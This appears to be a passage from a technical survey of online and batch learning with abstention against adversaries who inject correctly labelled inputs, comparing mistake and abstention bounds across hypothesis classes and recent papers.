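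The guarantee bounds the error on the batch by $\varepsilon$ even if an attacker knows the training data, $h$ and the algorithm, and chooses every test input. The attacker can make the learner abstain on the entire batch, but this affects no honest users if none of their inputs are in it. When honest users share the batch, the attacker can surround their inputs with suspicious ones so that the learner abstains on them too. The abstention bound limits this to a small share of the natural inputs, though the attacker may be able to choose which users are affected.

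Rare attacks are a more serious problem. The error bound is an average over the batch, so with 10,000 inputs and a limit of 7.6%, it allows 760 wrong labels. If the attacker altered only 500 inputs, all of them could be mislabelled without violating the guarantee. An attacker can also add familiar inputs to the batch, which increases the number of successful attacks that a fixed share $\varepsilon$ allows. To rule out wrong labels on a small number of altered inputs, the designer would need an $\varepsilon$ below those inputs' share of the batch, and by the lower bound, the required sample size grows with the square of $1/\varepsilon$.

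## Attacks inserted into a data stream, with and without knowledge of the distribution

A learner that responds to each input as it arrives has to train on the earlier inputs in the same stream, any of which an attacker may have supplied. In *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) modeled this problem and proved that a learner that knows the distribution of genuine inputs makes few errors, however much of the stream comes from the attacker. Later work has measured how much worse a learner does without that knowledge.

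### Inserted inputs with correct labels

Before the stream starts, the attacker fixes a distribution $D$ and a true classifier in the hypothesis class. Each of the $T$ rounds then has four steps:

1. The attacker decides whether to insert an input.
2. If so, it may choose any input at all. If not, the input is a fresh draw from $D$.
3. The learner sees the input and gives a label or abstains.
4. The learner sees the correct label, which comes from the true classifier for genuine and inserted inputs alike.

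Before it sees the genuine draw, the attacker has to decide whether to insert an input of its own. Otherwise it could suppress draws selectively, and the genuine inputs that got through would no longer be a fair sample of $D$. The attacker can make any number of insertions, and the learner is never told which inputs were genuine.

The combined error is the number of mistakes plus the number of wrong abstentions. A mistake is a wrong label on any input, and a wrong abstention is an abstention on a genuine draw. The learner can count its mistakes but never finds out how many of its abstentions were wrong.

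*Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Moïse Blanchard, Ezra Edelman and colleagues, November 2026) gives an example that fits these rules well. A processor guesses which way a program will branch and starts on that branch early, which saves time if the guess is right and wastes work if it is wrong. The program's output is correct whether the processor guesses right, guesses wrong or waits. A processor that waits is no slower than one that never guesses, so waiting is a disadvantage only on ordinary programs, where it gives up the speed-up.

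Thresholds between 0 and 1 show why the learner needs to abstain. If it must always answer, the attacker can keep inserting the midpoint of the uncertain stretch, and the learner will be wrong about half the time, no matter how long the stream is. The unanimous learner still makes no mistakes. Its chance of abstaining on the $n$-th genuine draw is at most $2/n$, as it was without an attacker, because insertions can only narrow the uncertain stretch. The expected number of wrong abstentions over a million rounds is therefore at most about 28.

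For most hypothesis classes, the unanimous learner abstains far too often. The star number of a class, which measures this problem, is the largest number $s$ for which there are $s$ inputs and a classifier $h_0$ such that, for each input, some other classifier in the class differs from $h_0$ on that input and none of the others. Thresholds have a star number of 2. Intervals have an infinite star number because, for any number of inputs that $h_0$ labels negative, each one has an interval that contains it and none of the others. Goel and colleagues, citing earlier work by Steve Hanneke, report that the unanimous learner's share of wrong abstentions is guaranteed to approach zero for every distribution only if the star number is finite.

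A learner that risks a few mistakes can do much better on intervals. It gives an input the label shared by its nearest earlier neighbours on both sides, and abstains if they differ. The two ends of the line count as negative. The learner can make only one mistake, on a positive input between two negative ones, and that mistake reveals roughly where the interval is. It abstains only on inputs next to one of the interval's two ends, so the probability of a wrong abstention on the $n$-th genuine draw is at most $4/n$. Over a million rounds, the expected number of wrong abstentions is therefore at most about 53.

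### Shattering probability

To extend this idea to any hypothesis class, Goel and colleagues needed a measure of uncertainty that falls whenever the learner makes a mistake. Their measure is the shattering probability. For a version space $V$,

$$\rho_k(V) = \Pr_{x_1,\dots,x_k\sim D}\left[V \text{ can label } x_1,\dots,x_k \text{ in every possible way}\right].$$

For $k=1$, this is the probability that a genuine draw lands in the disagreement region. For $k$ above the VC dimension $d$, it is zero.

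Suppose that genuine inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and that the learner has seen negative inputs at 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9. The true interval must fit into one of the ten gaps. Any new input could be positive, so $\rho_1 = 1$, as at the start. But two new inputs can both be positive only if they share a gap, so $\rho_2$ has fallen from 1 to 0.1. If the next input is at 0.55 and is negative, $\rho_2$ falls slightly, to 0.095. If it is positive, the interval must contain 0.55 and lie between 0.5 and 0.6, so $\rho_2$ falls to 0.005. The learner should answer "negative", because if that answer is wrong, the correct label reduces $\rho_2$ twentyfold.

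The algorithm for a known distribution starts at level $k=d$ and proceeds as follows:

1. For a new input, compute $\rho_k$ for the version space that would remain after each label.
2. If both values are at least 60% of the current $\rho_k$, abstain. Otherwise, give the label with the larger value.
3. After seeing the correct label, update the version space. If $\rho_k$ is now at most $T^{-k}$, go down to level $k-1$.
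4. Once $\rho_1$ is at most $1/T$, answer only where all remaining classifiers agree.

Every mistake at level $k$ leaves the version space with the smaller value, which is less than 60% of the old $\rho_k$. The value starts at 1 or less, and the level ends when it falls to $T^{-k}$, so level $k$ has at most about $k\ln T/\ln(1/0.6)$ mistakes, or roughly $2k\ln T$. Summing over the $d$ levels gives order $d^2\log T$ mistakes.

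Bounding the wrong abstentions takes one inequality. Let $V_+$ and $V_-$ be the version spaces that would remain after each label for $x$. If either can label $k$ draws in every way, so can $V$. If both can, then $V$ can label those $k$ draws together with $x$ in every way. Therefore

$$\rho_k(V_+) + \rho_k(V_-) \leq \rho_k(V) + \Pr\left[V \text{ can label } x, x_1,\dots,x_k \text{ in every way}\right].$$

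When $x$ is a genuine draw, the last term averages $\rho_{k+1}(V)$. The learner abstains only if the left side is at least $1.2\,\rho_k(V)$, which requires the last term to be at least $0.2\,\rho_k(V)$. By Markov's inequality, this happens with probability at most $5\rho_{k+1}(V)/\rho_k(V)$. At level $k$, $\rho_{k+1}(V)$ is at most $T^{-(k+1)}$ and $\rho_k(V)$ is above $T^{-k}$, so the probability is at most $5/T$ per genuine draw. Each level therefore adds at most five wrong abstentions on average, and the total is at most $6d$.

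The combined error is therefore $O(d^2\log T)$, even against an attacker who reacts to everything the learner does. (*Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, Carolin Heinzler's 2025 master's thesis, corrected some inaccuracies in the proofs.) For intervals and a million rounds, the count above gives at most 83 mistakes and six wrong abstentions. The special rule for intervals has a similar total, so the general method is only slightly worse here.

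Goel and colleagues conjectured that $d^2$ could be reduced to $d$, and Blanchard and colleagues proved it. Instead of working through the levels one at a time, their learner combines them into

$$\Theta(V) = \sum_{k=0}^{d} T^k\rho_k(V),$$

where $\rho_0 = 1$ as long as some classifier remains. It abstains if both labels would leave more than three quarters of $\Theta$. The sum starts at no more than $(1+T)^d$ and never falls below 1, so there can be at most $d\ln(1+T)/\ln(4/3)$ mistakes. For $d=10$ and a million rounds this is 480, compared with about 1,500 for the method of 2023, and the expected number of wrong abstentions is at most two in the whole stream.

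#### What "known" means here

The algorithm needs exact values of extremely small probabilities. Over a million rounds, it has to detect when $\rho_2$ has fallen to $10^{-12}$ for intervals, and the corresponding number for $d=10$ is $10^{-60}$. Edelman and Goel point out in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (February 2026) that naive estimation of these quantities from samples would take $T^{O(d)}$ draws, far more than the stream contains.

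A simpler way to use the distribution, taking majority votes over a finite list of classifiers, doesn't work because the attacker's insertions can rule out every classifier on the list. A learner that knows $D$ could list about $T^{O(d)}$ classifiers such that every member of the hypothesis class almost agrees with one of them on genuine inputs. Majority votes make few mistakes as long as one classifier on the list is always right, but this list is accurate only for genuine inputs.

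### Learning from a contaminated history

A learner that doesn't know $D$ can use only its history. It could try to estimate $\rho_1$ by leaving out each past input in turn and checking whether the others determine its label. This would work well if all past inputs were genuine. In the interval example with nine negative inputs, none of the nine labels follows from the other eight, so the estimate is 100%, which is correct. If the attacker then inserts 991 copies of 0.5, the version space doesn't change, but each copy determines the label of the others, so only eight of the 1,000 labels are not determined by the remaining inputs. The estimate falls to 0.8%, while the true value is still 100%.

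In 2023, Goel and colleagues showed how to avoid this for hypothesis classes of VC dimension 1 and for axis-aligned rectangles. In both cases the combined error is of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors.

The rule for rectangles in a plane shows how a learner can use an untrusted history. The learner keeps track of the smallest rectangle that contains all the positive inputs so far. Suppose this rectangle's right edge is at 60, and a new input arrives at 80, within the rectangle's vertical range. If the input is positive, the rectangle has to stretch to 80. The learner counts the earlier inputs whose horizontal position is between 60 and 80. If there are at least $\alpha$ of them, it answers "negative", and otherwise it abstains.

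Each mistake stretches the rectangle past at least $\alpha$ earlier inputs. The rectangle can pass each input only once horizontally and once vertically, so there are at most $2T/\alpha$ mistakes, plus possibly one on the first positive input, whatever the attacker inserted. The learner abstains on a genuine negative input only if it is among the $\alpha$ genuine draws just outside one of the true rectangle's four sides, since insertions can only raise the number of inputs the rectangle would have to pass. Among the first $n$ genuine draws, at most $4\alpha$ negative ones and four positive ones can cause an abstention. By symmetry, the latest draw is no more likely than any other to be one of these, so the total number of wrong abstentions is of order $\alpha\log T$. Setting $\alpha$ near $\sqrt T$ balances mistakes against wrong abstentions.

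### A tree that forces order $\sqrt T$ errors

It wasn't clear in 2023 whether a better algorithm could reduce the error to order $\log T$ without knowing $D$. Edelman and Goel proved that this is impossible in general, even for VC dimension 1.

Let $T$ be one million, and let the inputs be the nodes of a deep tree in which every node has 1,000 children. Each classifier labels the nodes on one path down from the root positive and all other nodes negative. Two nodes on different branches can't both be positive, and a node can't be positive if one of its ancestors is negative. So no pair of nodes can take all four combinations of labels, and the VC dimension is 1.

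1. The attacker picks a random path as the true classifier and divides the stream into 1,000 blocks of 1,000 rounds.
2. In each block, the inputs are random children of one node on the path. Exactly one of the 1,000 children is on the path, and so positive. The next block moves one level down.
3. The attacker picks one block at random. The distribution in that block is $D$ and its inputs are genuine. The inputs in the other 999 blocks are insertions.

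The stream looks the same whichever block is genuine. Consider a round in which a new child appears, the block's positive child hasn't appeared yet, and more than one child is left. The answer "negative" is wrong with probability at least 1/1,000, and "positive" is wrong at least half the time. Abstaining is wrong with probability 1/1,000, the chance that this block is the genuine one. The learner's expected error in such a round is therefore at least 1/1,000, whatever it does. A block contains about 430 such rounds, and knowing one block's positive child doesn't help the learner find the next block's. Over 1,000 blocks, the expected combined error is at least about 430, and in general it is of order $\sqrt T$.

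A learner that knew $D$ would make at most one error on this stream. It would recognise the genuine block, answer "negative" there for every new child, and abstain outside the block, since knowing $D$ lets it tell that those abstentions carry no penalty.

Thresholds and intervals don't have this gap, since their learners reach order $\log T$ without knowing $D$. No result that depends only on the VC dimension can match that rate, because thresholds and the tree both have $d=1$.

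Changing the block length reduces one kind of error but increases the other. With 100 blocks of 10,000 rounds and 10,000 children per node, a learner that answers "negative" for every new child makes about 63 mistakes, one for each block in which the positive child appears. A learner that always abstains when unsure makes about 4,300 wrong abstentions. Yu and Blanchard (2026) generalized this trade-off in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, proving that for any $a$ between 0 and 1, an attacker can force either order $T^a$ mistakes or order $T^{1-a}$ wrong abstentions. With a suitable threshold, the 2023 learner for VC dimension 1 achieves both rates up to a logarithmic factor, so the trade-off is essentially exact for such classes.

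### Half-planes

Edelman and Goel also found the principle behind the two 2023 algorithms and extended it. The learner scores every group of $k$ past inputs by how much would remain uncertain about the group if the learner knew only the other labels. The potential is the sum of these scores. If one of the two possible labels for a new input would reduce the potential by at least $\alpha$, the learner predicts the other label. Otherwise it abstains.

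Every mistake therefore reduces the potential by at least $\alpha$. A new input can't raise the scores of existing groups, and it adds only the groups that contain it, at most order $T^{k-1}$ of them. The potential can grow by at most order $T^k$ in total, so there are at most order $T^k/\alpha$ mistakes. The bound on wrong abstentions depends on how many genuine draws are attackable, meaning that some set of correctly labelled insertions would make the learner abstain on them. With a suitable score, at most order $(\alpha + T^{k-1})^{1/k}$ of the genuine draws are attackable. The chance that the latest draw is attackable falls as $1/n$, as it did for rectangles.

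For half-planes, where a straight line separates the two labels, the score uses pairs of points and counts the possible answers to which point lies further in the direction in which the labels turn positive. An answer can determine the label of another input. If $u$ lies further in that direction than $v$, and $z$ is positive, then $z + (u-v)$ is also positive. With $k=2$, there are order $T^2/\alpha$ mistakes and order $\sqrt{\alpha}$ wrong abstentions, up to logarithmic factors. Both are of order $T^{2/3}$ when $\alpha = T^{4/3}$.

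The certificate dimension generalises this calculation. It is 3 for a class if there is some fixed $n$ such that any $n$ correctly labelled inputs include one whose label follows from the labels of the others and a single fact about two of those others, where the fact can take only finitely many values. A dimension of $k$ gives a combined error of order $T^{1-1/k}$. The inference dimension, an older and stricter measure from active learning, allows only comparisons of how far inputs lie from the boundary and requires any $k$ inputs to include one whose label follows from the rest. It is 5 for half-planes, which gives only $T^{4/5}$, and infinite for linear separators in three or more dimensions.

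Earlier work had shown that without abstention, an attacker who adds correctly labelled training examples can defeat any learner of half-planes on a chosen test input. An attacker can still do this in a stream, but each attack may take many insertions. If the learner abstains on the inserted examples or labels them correctly, the whole attack adds only one to its combined error. The guarantee therefore limits the number of successful attacks but does not protect any particular user.

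### AbstainBoost

Yu and Blanchard gave the first learner that works for every class of finite VC dimension without knowledge of $D$. They assume an oblivious attacker, who fixes all insertions before the stream starts.

With a clean sample of order $d^2/\varepsilon$ draws from the distribution, up to logarithmic factors, the learner can estimate shattering probabilities well enough to make at most order $d^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$ mistakes and order $\varepsilon T$ wrong abstentions. It can't estimate a probability as small as $10^{-60}$, so in each round it chooses a level $k$ at which the probabilities are large enough to estimate.

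AbstainBoost has no clean sample, so it runs a separate candidate learner for every possible choice of rounds to treat as clean. One of these choices is right, but which one is unknown. The algorithm discards any candidate that makes too many mistakes and ignores the first $s$ predictions of each remaining one. A remaining candidate that makes many more than $s$ predictions has been right nearly every time, so a majority vote among such candidates is usually right too.

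Combining $L$ candidates adds order $T\log L/s$ mistakes and $s\log L$ wrong abstentions. Ignoring $d$ and logarithmic factors, $\log L$ is about $1/\varepsilon$, the size of the clean sample. Setting $s = \varepsilon^2T$ keeps the added abstentions at $\varepsilon T$ and gives $1/\varepsilon^3$ mistakes. With $\varepsilon = T^{-a}$, AbstainBoost makes order $T^{3a}$ mistakes and $d^2T^{1-a}$ wrong abstentions, up to logarithms, for any $a$ up to $1/3$. At $a = 1/4$, both are of order $T^{3/4}$.

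These rates describe very long streams. For $d=2$, $a=1/4$ and a million rounds, the constants in the proof require a clean sample of about 36 million draws, more than the stream contains. There are also too many candidates to run the algorithm. The analysis of a single candidate may be more useful in practice, because it applies to a designer who has a trusted sample. With $n$ clean draws, the learner makes only order $d^2\log n$ mistakes, and its wrong abstentions fall roughly as $d^2T/n$.

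### The square-root rate for every class

Blanchard and colleagues closed the gap between $T^{3a}$ and $T^a$ for oblivious attackers in November 2026. Their learner needs no clean sample and doesn't estimate a probability. A group of past inputs is free if the class can still label it in every possible way while all other past labels stay fixed. The learner adds up $\beta^{|U|}$ over all free groups $U$, including the empty one, where $\beta$ is a small number. It abstains on a new input if more than three quarters of this sum would remain whichever label the input received.

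In the interval example, each of the nine negative inputs is free by itself, as are the eight pairs of neighbours, so the sum is $1 + 9\beta + 8\beta^2$. If the attacker inserts 991 copies of 0.5, the groups that contain 0.5 drop out and the sum becomes $1 + 8\beta + 6\beta^2$. The copies no longer dominate the measure, because it doesn't divide by the length of the history.

A new input raises the sum by a factor of at most $1+\beta$, and a mistake reduces it by at least a quarter. The sum never falls below 1, so there are at most about $3.5\beta T$ mistakes. In any history, at most about $2d/\beta$ of the inputs would each cause the learner to abstain if moved to the end. Since the genuine draws are equally likely to come in any order, the $n$-th one causes a wrong abstention with probability at most about $2d/(\beta n)$. Adding these probabilities bounds the expected number of wrong abstentions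 by about $(2d/\beta)\ln T$, and giving more weight to older inputs removes the logarithm.

For every class of finite VC dimension, the learner makes on the order of $T^a$ mistakes and $dT^{1-a}$ wrong abstentions. Balancing the two gives a rate of $\sqrt{dT}$, which the authors prove is the best possible in general by running up to $d$ copies of the tree construction at once. Computing the sum would typically take time exponential in $d$, and they leave an efficient algorithm as an open problem.

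### Attackers who adapt

An adaptive attacker chooses each insertion after seeing the earlier genuine draws and the learner's answers. This invalidates the argument about the order of the draws, because a different order would have led to different insertions. It also threatens AbstainBoost, because the attacker can steer the learner towards a version space for which the clean sample happens to give a misleading estimate.

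Yu and Blanchard handle adaptive attackers only for classes of finite reduction dimension, such as linear separators. In these classes, a limited number of labelled examples can produce only a limited variety of version spaces on any finite set of inputs, so the clean sample is accurate for all of them at once. In March 2026 they asked whether every class of finite VC dimension is learnable against adaptive attackers. In November, Blanchard and colleagues improved the rates to order $T^a$ and $T^{1-a}$, apart from factors that depend on the class and on $\log T$, but they still needed a finite reduction dimension and listed the question as open. For linear separators in a plane, those factors come to about 16 million when $T$ is one million, with constants set to 1, so the bound guarantees nothing for streams of that length.

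*Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026), also published in November, uses brackets instead. A bracket is a pair of classifiers, one of which is positive wherever the other is. It gives a label where the two agree and abstains where they differ. For thresholds, the bracket from 0.40 to 0.45 labels inputs below 0.40 negative and inputs from 0.45 upwards positive, and abstains in between. At regular intervals, the learner builds a collection of brackets such that every classifier in the class lies inside one of them, and no bracket abstains on any input seen so far. The learner doesn't need to know which past inputs were genuine draws, because every bracket labels all of them. If the brackets come from a class of finite VC dimension, they will rarely abstain on new genuine draws either. In each round, the learner picks a bracket at random, giving less weight to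 those that have made mistakes.

This method works against adaptive attackers for linear separators and for neural networks whose units output 0 or 1. For half-planes and a million rounds, with constants set to 1, it gives between 5,000 and 6,000 errors of each kind. It requires a manageable number of brackets, so it also leaves the question open for some classes.

The table compares how the combined errors grow, ignoring constants, logarithmic factors (except in the first row) and the dependence on the class.

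| Distribution | Hypothesis class | Attacker | Growth | At $T$ = 1 million | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | any of finite VC dimension | adaptive | $\log T$ | 14 | Goel and colleagues |
| Unknown | VC dimension 1, rectangles | adaptive | $\sqrt T$ | 1,000 | Goel and colleagues |
| Unknown | half-planes | adaptive | $T^{2/3}$ | 10,000 | Edelman and Goel |
| Unknown | half-planes | adaptive | $\sqrt T$ | 1,000 | Montasser |
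| Unknown | any of finite VC dimension | oblivious | $T^{3/4}$ | 31,600 | Yu and Blanchard |
| Unknown | any of finite VC dimension | oblivious | $\sqrt T$ | 1,000 | Blanchard and colleagues |

About 3% of the stream is 31,600 errors, and 0.1% is 1,000. At this length, not knowing the distribution multiplies the number of errors by about 70, and this factor grows with $T$.

### Hidden and noisy labels

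In many applications, the learner sees the correct label only if it makes a prediction. The 2023 guarantee for a known distribution is unchanged, because its proof uses labels only from rounds where the learner predicts. When the distribution is unknown, the learner can't keep only the labelled part of its history, because its own decisions selected those inputs and they no longer arrive in a random order. Yu and Blanchard solve this by giving each candidate learner a guess at the few labels it will need, which increases the power of $d$ in the bound from 2 to 10/3. Blanchard and colleagues instead store every input without its label, use labels only after mistakes, and restart the version space at intervals. Against oblivious attackers, hidden labels then increase the bound by only a constant factor, plus a term of order $d\log^3T$.

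Noisy labels make the problem harder, because a single label can no longer rule out a classifier. Heinzler began to address this in 2025 for thresholds under random classification noise, where each label is equally likely to be flipped. The main difficulty is deciding when the evidence is strong enough to narrow the version space. Heinzler adapts the unanimous learner to this setting and proves bounds on both mistakes and wrong abstentions, but finds obstacles to doing the same with shattering probabilities.

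Montasser goes further and lets the attacker choose every label. The learner then aims to make not many more mistakes than the best classifier in the class makes on the same stream. Brackets still work because the learner reduces a bracket's weight after a mistake instead of ruling the bracket out. Over $T$ rounds, the excess mistakes and the wrong abstentions are each of order $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithms and factors that depend on the class. Ignoring those factors, that is 10,000 of each in a million rounds. However, the best classifier may itself make many mistakes. If the attacker mislabels a tenth of the stream in a way that no classifier in the class can match, the best classifier makes 100,000 mistakes, and the guarantee allows the learner to make about 110,000.
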